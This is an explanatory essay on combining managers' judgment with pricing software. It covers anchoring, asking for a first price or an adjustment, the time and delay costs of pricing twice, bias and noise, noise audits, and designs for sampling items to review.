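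Now suppose she is fully anchored, which in this model means she treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth and adds her own random errors to it. The pair then picks the best price only about 55 percent of the time. She still departs from the algorithm's first choice, but her reasons are no longer connected to what the item is worth, so she replaces the best price with a worse one more often than she corrects the algorithm's mistakes. Donahue and colleagues prove that full anchoring always makes the pair worse than the algorithm alone, no matter how accurate the person would otherwise have been or how many options she sees.

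Full anchoring is an extreme assumption. In the researchers' simulations with five items, partly anchored people could still improve on the algorithm if the anchoring was weak or the shortlist was short. But even a fully independent person doesn't always help. With three items and a shortlist of two, she improves on a more accurate algorithm only if its advantage over her is very small. A firm whose software is much better than its managers therefore has little reason to expect better prices from letting them choose from a shortlist, even if they are completely independent. The model covers only choices from a list, so it doesn't show how much anchoring hurts when managers can enter any price.

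A firm could also use a rule to choose which price to use for each item, as Gao and colleagues did with the Iowa house-price data. Their rule rarely called for a human revision, even when revisions carried no penalty. It called for about 40 percent fewer when each revision was penalized as much as one extra percentage point of pricing error, and none when the penalty was ten percentage points. The average error hardly changed, and a version that could never call for revisions did just as well.

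These results provide little evidence on whether a firm should ask for a first price. Everyone in the data had already given one, so the researchers did not count the burden of collecting it. The rule seldom used the first price as the final price, but it was an input to the choice among options for every house. How much that helped is uncertain, because the rule's advantage over the software was fragile.

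In another test, Gao and colleagues used chest X-rays that 159 radiologists had assessed. For each X-ray and condition, a rule could use the AI's probability, the assessment of an unaided radiologist, or that of a radiologist who had seen the AI's answer. When human input was free, the rule used unaided radiologists for 39 of the 65 test X-rays in judging whether the lungs had cloudy areas. For abnormalities around the heart, it used them for only 4 of the 65 and used radiologists who had seen the AI's answer for 47. This mix was slightly more accurate than always using radiologists who had seen the AI's answer. The result is tentative because the test had only 65 X-rays, but it suggests that it may be best to hide the software's answer for some kinds of items and show it for others.

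Zalando's experiments suggest another kind of rule, because the company could use its own forecasts to identify in advance which overrides were likely to hurt profit. But a rule that relies only on the software's data tends to miss cases where the manager knows something that isn't in those data. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose using human judgment to separate cases that an algorithm can't distinguish. For example, a landlord could group apartments that are identical in the software's data and check whether the ones managers first priced higher also rent for more. If they do, the managers are noticing something missing from the data, and the landlord should give their prices more weight within that group.

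Which method works best may also depend on how much past data a firm has. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) compared ways of combining human judgment with a model's demand forecasts. The authors' own method, which uses human judgment while training the model, was more accurate than letting people adjust the model's forecasts, combining two finished forecasts, or giving the model the human forecast as an extra input. A firm needs a record of human judgments to train a model this way, and people's first prices would provide one.

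### Should the firm ask for a price or an adjustment?

So far, the human input has been a complete price. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose asking the person how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for her own forecast. They prove in simplified models that this leads to more accurate predictions when human judgments contain random error.

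For example, suppose the software correctly values everything in its records, but features missing from them, such as damp or a good view, change an apartment's rent by amounts with a standard deviation of $60. The manager can estimate the effect of these features with an error of $30. But if she has to set the whole rent, she also has to value the floor area, the location and everything else in the records, which adds an independent error of $100.

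If the firm has only her complete price, it can't tell whether a rent $100 below the software's reflects damp or a random error. The best it can do is move the software's rent about a quarter of the way toward hers, which leaves a typical error of $52. If it asks only for the adjustment, it can apply 80 percent of her answer, and the typical error falls to $27. With no human input, the typical error would be $60.

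This advantage depends on the manager knowing what the software already uses. If she takes off $50 for an old bathroom that is already in the records, the firm will count the bathroom twice. A vendor could help by listing the facts behind each recommendation without showing the price. The manager could then state her adjustment before she sees the recommended price, so it couldn't influence her.

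An adjustment is also a poor check on the facts the software does use. Suppose somebody entered an apartment's floor area as 900 square feet instead of 700, making the recommended rent $300 too high. A manager who knows nothing unusual about the apartment will correctly answer that no adjustment is necessary, and the error will go through. If she had set a complete rent first, it would probably have been far below the software's, and the firm would have looked for the reason. Asking for an adjustment is therefore better when the software's data are reliable but incomplete. If the main worry is that the software is badly wrong, it is better to ask for a complete price first.

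## What does pricing twice cost in time and consistency?

Asking employees to set a price before they see the software's price takes extra time, though it can reveal disagreement that the final price hides. It may also make a firm's prices less consistent, because employees who price on their own tend to agree less than employees who have all seen the same number.

### How long does a first price take?

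None of the pricing experiments described so far compared the two orders, so they can't show how much time a human-first workflow adds. Studies of radiologists come closer, although reading a scan is very different from setting a rent.

In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who diagnosed before seeing the AI's output took an average of 189 seconds per X-ray, compared with 191 seconds for those who saw the output from the start. The medians were 152 and 139 seconds. The researchers had expected diagnosing first to take much longer. But there were few participants, and their average times ranged from about one minute to more than six, so the data are also consistent with diagnosing first adding more than a minute per X-ray.

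The radiologists who diagnosed before seeing the AI's output often spent little time on it and rarely changed their answers. This may partly explain why their workflow was quick.

Research on lung scans suggests a larger delay. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) combined earlier studies that compared reading with and without software. Reading took about 78 seconds longer per scan when radiologists used the software after their own reading, and about 11 seconds less when they used it from the start. The first figure comes from three studies and the second from two, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

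An earlier review, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, reports the same pattern in reading times. In the two reviewed studies that compared the orders, radiologists detected about 2 percentage points more of the nodules when they read the scan first, so the extra time may improve accuracy somewhat.

Asking people to answer before they see the software's answer probably adds only a second look if they would have examined the whole case anyway, but if they would have used the software to skip work, they also lose the time it would have saved. That saving can be large. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of lung screening, cites one study in which the median reading time was 86 seconds with AI and 160 without it.

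A property manager who already studies every apartment before accepting a recommended rent would lose little time by entering her own estimate before seeing the software's. For a manager who accepts recommendations in bulk, nearly all the time spent making those estimates would be extra.

### Six hundred prices a day

A manager who is responsible for 600 prices a day and takes 40 seconds to form each first price would need 6 hours and 40 minutes, which leaves little time for anything else. The 40 seconds are an assumption, but *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports similar times from an experiment on predictions. People averaged 41 seconds per estimate both with no help and with an AI's recommendation, and 57 seconds when the recommendation came with evidence. So a recommendation doesn't always save time, at least for people who have to enter an estimate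 either way.

If the manager's time costs $30 an hour, the first prices cost $200 a day, or about 33 cents each. For a landlord who signs ten leases a day, that is $20 per lease, which is very little compared with a year's rent of $24,000. But a shop that sells only a few $10 shirts at each price could easily spend more on the first price than a better price would earn. An average category at Zalando contains about 39,000 products, so one round of first prices would take 433 hours, and the algorithm chooses new discounts every week.

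Reviewing disagreements also takes time. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, about 16 percent had gaps large enough to trigger a review, and most of these were false alarms. At that rate, 600 prices a day would produce about 97 reviews, which at three minutes each would add nearly five hours of work.

### What does a delay cost?

If no price takes effect until the manager has recorded her own, the old prices stay in place while she works. When she goes through 600 prices in 6 hours and 40 minutes, the average price change is delayed by 3 hours and 20 minutes.

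Suppose a hotel charges €100 for a room, and a concert announcement raises the best price to €110. If the hotel sells one room an hour at either price, each hour of delay costs €10, so the average wait costs about €33. If the best price rose only to €101, the same wait would cost about €3. A few hours' delay would hardly matter at the nine European hotels described earlier, where managers changed a given price about once a month, but it would matter much more to a business whose best price changes several times a day.

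One solution is to let the software's price take effect immediately but hide it from the manager until she has recorded her own. Waiting for her price then delays only the correction of errors. This works well if the software is usually right, but a badly wrong price can attract bookings before anyone notices. The firm could therefore hold back unusually large changes until the manager has recorded her price.

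Delay can also distort the comparison between the two prices. Suppose the manager records €100 at nine in the morning, and the software raises its price from €100 to €106 at noon after a burst of bookings. If she sees the software's price at one o'clock, the €6 gap reflects bookings that came in after she made her estimate. To avoid this, the firm should save the software's price when she records hers and compare those two.

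### Bias and noise

A firm can lose customers when its prices are inconsistent. Harvard Business Review's *Noise* describes a longtime customer of a financial services company who accidentally sent the same application to two offices. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same item. It can arise between people or within one person, such as a doctor who decides differently in the morning and in the afternoon (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, *Noise*, 2021).

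Noise is one of two parts of the error in a group's judgments. Suppose several managers price the same apartment. Their bias is the average of their errors, and their noise is the standard deviation of their prices around their own average. Each manager's error is the bias plus her personal deviation from the average. Squaring these errors and averaging them gives

mean squared error = bias² + 2 × bias × average deviation + noise²

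The deviations average zero by definition, so the middle term disappears:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here means bias in the price of a single apartment. Software that overprices half of its apartments by $100 and underprices the rest by $100 has no bias on average, but managers who copy its prices repeat its error on every apartment.

A displayed price reduces noise because it pulls everyone toward the same number. Suppose an apartment should rent for $2,000, and the managers' own prices average $2,000 with a standard deviation of $100. If they all give the software's price a weight of 0.7 and their own a weight of 0.3, the standard deviation falls to $30, whether or not the software is right. The table shows how the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) changes.

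| What managers see | Bias | Noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software price | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| A price that is $50 too high | $35 | $30 | $46 |
| A price that is $200 too high | $140 | $30 | $143 |

When the software's error is smaller, the fall in noise easily outweighs the error the managers now share. When it is larger, the managers agree just as closely but price less accurately than they would have without the software. A firm that measured only agreement would see the same improvement in both cases.

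If the managers have no bias of their own, seeing the software's price makes them more accurate as long as

software error < human noise × √((2 − weight) ÷ weight)

If staff give the software's price a weight of 0.7, the firm can tolerate a software error of up to about $136. If they copy the software's price, that limit falls to $100, the same as their own noise. A firm with noisier staff can tolerate a larger software error.

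However, a shared number doesn't always increase agreement. If the software shows $2,300, and half of the managers copy it while the others ignore it, noise rises from $100 to about $166 because the prices now cluster around two different values. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem from a pilot study on predicting crime. Advice that was right only 58 percent of the time made people agree more on some cases but less on others, typically where it drew some of them away from a correct answer.

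Asking for the human price first should therefore make final prices noisier if it leads people to follow good software less. Among the veterinary radiologists, agreement was 0.49 in the group that diagnosed first and 0.55 in the AI-first group, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had expected the AI-first group to agree less with one another where the AI was probably wrong, but found no sign of this.

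A firm can avoid most of this inconsistency by using first prices only to trigger reviews. Noise in those prices then causes extra reviews but mostly doesn't affect what customers are charged.

### Thirty apartments, priced twice

The main experiment in *(De)Noise* measured agreement and accuracy. Its 643 American participants, recruited online, estimated the prices of 30 apartments on New York's Upper West Side, using the same data as the New York experiments described earlier. They first practiced on ten other apartments and saw the correct answers. The researchers scored the estimates against listing prices, which aren't necessarily what buyers paid.

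After pricing all 30 apartments without help, participants reviewed their estimates in one of five ways. Two groups reviewed the apartments one at a time, the first without help and the second with a statistical model's price, rounded to the nearest $100,000. The other three groups reviewed 15 pairs of apartments. One group saw random pairs. The other two saw pairs that, according to a second model, most people would rank the other way. One of these two groups also learned what most people would say.

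The table shows the results. Disagreement is the average distance between a person's estimate and the average estimate for the same apartment.

| How participants reviewed their estimates | Estimates changed | Change in average error | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one, no help | 29% | −$7,600 | −$2,300 |
| Random pairs | 29% | −$400 | +$7,800 |
| One by one, with the model's price | 67% | −$104,900 | −$122,200 |
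| Pairs in an unusual order | 39% | −$33,100 | −$26,500 |
| Pairs in an unusual order, with the majority's view | 43% | −$28,100 | −$26,300 |

Reviewing without help or in random pairs did not reliably improve accuracy or agreement, so nearly all of the improvement in the group that saw the model's price came from that price. The Iowa house-price experiment could not test this because it had no group that reconsidered without the software.

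Some of the extra agreement came from copying. Participants replaced about 31 percent of their estimates with the model's exact figure, so they shared its errors, which averaged about $143,000 on test apartments. But the model was accurate enough to improve their estimates overall. Participants had also tended to guess too low, and they did so less after the reviews.

The pairs chosen by the second model were much less effective than the model's price at correcting dollar amounts, but both methods reduced the share of apartment pairs priced in the wrong order by about 5 percentage points. A landlord could use such comparisons to catch a two-bedroom apartment priced below a similar one-bedroom next door.

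This method doesn't require data on true prices, because the second model was trained on 800 people's opinions about which of two apartments cost more. But this also makes the model better at predicting the majority's view (98 percent correct) than the true order (88.5 percent). If the majority overlooks something, the person who noticed it is asked to think again.

The experiment also provides some evidence on time. Participants who reviewed one by one took less time than they had for their original estimates, even when they saw the model's price. Those who saw pairs in an unusual order without an explanation took longer. This suggests that in a human-first workflow, setting the first price takes more time than revising it.

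Every participant gave a first estimate before receiving any help, so the experiment can't show how much consistency a firm would lose by switching from software-first to human-first pricing. It does show that after people record a first price, seeing the same recommendation can still bring their prices much closer together. The participants were members of the public who had no price to defend at work, so property managers might revise less.

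### How much do professionals disagree?

A firm can measure how much its employees' judgments vary with a noise audit, in which several employees judge the same cases separately. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes one that two of *Noise*'s authors ran at an insurance company. The median difference between underwriters' prices for identical policies was 55 percent. Among claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43 percent. When the authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10 percent.

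Kahneman explains the measure in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). It is the difference between the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of the two premiums. He gives the result as 50 percent. Premiums of $7,250 and $12,750 differ by $5,500 and average $10,000, which gives 55 percent. The executives' 10 percent would correspond to premiums of $9,500 and $10,500.

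These figures come from one insurer, and managers who price apartments may well disagree less, since they can look up rents for similar apartments nearby. A landlord could check by having five managers price the same 20 apartments. At 40 seconds each, the 100 prices would take 67 minutes of staff time. The landlord could also have each manager reprice a few apartments some weeks later to see how much her prices change. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite research in which pathologists' assessments of the same samples at different times had a correlation of only 0.61.

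If the managers see a recommendation before they price the apartments, the audit will understate their noise. An audit also can't detect bias, because five managers who all overlook the same damp basement can still agree on a price. It does give the landlord a figure for the managers' noise to compare with the software's typical error.

### Asking for fewer first prices

A firm can ask the manager for a first price on only a random sample of items. If it samples 5 percent of the 600 daily prices, the manager has to come up with only 30, which takes 20 minutes.

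A sample this small can still detect a widespread fault. Suppose an update makes the software misprice 10 percent of items, and the manager's first price reveals the problem on half of the affected items she sees. Each price in the sample then has a 5 percent chance of exposing the fault, so the chance of catching it at least once in a day is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

After two days, the chance is about 95 percent. If the fault affects only 1 percent of items, the chance is 14 percent on the first day but about 95 percent after 20 working days, provided the firm draws a new sample each day.

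The manager could catch an affected price without recognizing the fault behind it. On an average day, the sample would contain three affected items, of which the manager would catch one or two. If 13 percent of correct prices also cause false alarms, as in the earlier example, the other 27 items would add three or four. To identify the fault, the firm would have to collect disagreements for several days and look for a shared feature, such as a floor plan or a neighborhood.

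Sampling is unlikely to catch an isolated error in time. If someone mistypes the floor area of one apartment, that apartment has a 5 percent chance of being in the day's sample, and the manager has a 50 percent chance of noticing the problem if it is. The firm therefore has a 2.5 percent chance of catching the error that day, and a tenant could sign a lease at the wrong rent that afternoon, before the next sample.

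To catch isolated errors, the firm has to look where they are most likely or most expensive. It could ask for the human price first on expensive apartments, since a 5 percent error costs $500 a month on a $10,000 apartment but only $100 on a $2,000 one. But it would then miss a fault that affects only cheap studios, even if the studios together bring in more rent than the expensive apartments.

Another option is to ask people to set a price first on unusual items, such as apartments with odd layouts, few comparable leases or a large overnight change in the recommended rent. Rastogi and colleagues used similar reasoning when they gave people more time on cases where the AI was unsure. In the New York experiments, people followed the software too closely on an unusual apartment, so a first price could be especially useful for such apartments.

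The table compares these designs in an example with 12 unrelated errors among the 600 prices. Six of the errors are in a group of 60 unusual items. The manager again notices half of the errors she could find.

| Items that need a first price | Time per day | Errors caught per day, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 6 |
| 30 at random | 20 minutes | 0.3 |
| 30 of the 60 unusual items | 20 minutes | 1.5 |
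| All 60 unusual items | 40 minutes | 3 |

In this example, checking only unusual apartments catches five times as many errors per hour as random sampling. But the firm can pick out unusual apartments only by the features it has recorded, and it won't learn how often the software misprices ordinary-looking apartments unless it samples some of those too.

A random sample also lets the firm measure how much the displayed price influences its managers, because the human-first items should otherwise be similar to the rest. After 60 working days, the firm would have 1,800 human-first final prices to compare with the others. If these are further from the software's prices on average, asking for the human price first is changing what the firm charges. The firm has to choose the sample before managers see any of the day's recommendations, and managers may take more care with items they know are in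 the sample.

The firm can also split its 20 minutes between 20 first prices on unusual items and 10 on random ones. The manager would then catch an average of one isolated error a day among the unusual items. If a fault affected 10 percent of prices, the random items would still have a 40 percent chance of exposing it on the first day and a 92 percent chance within five days.
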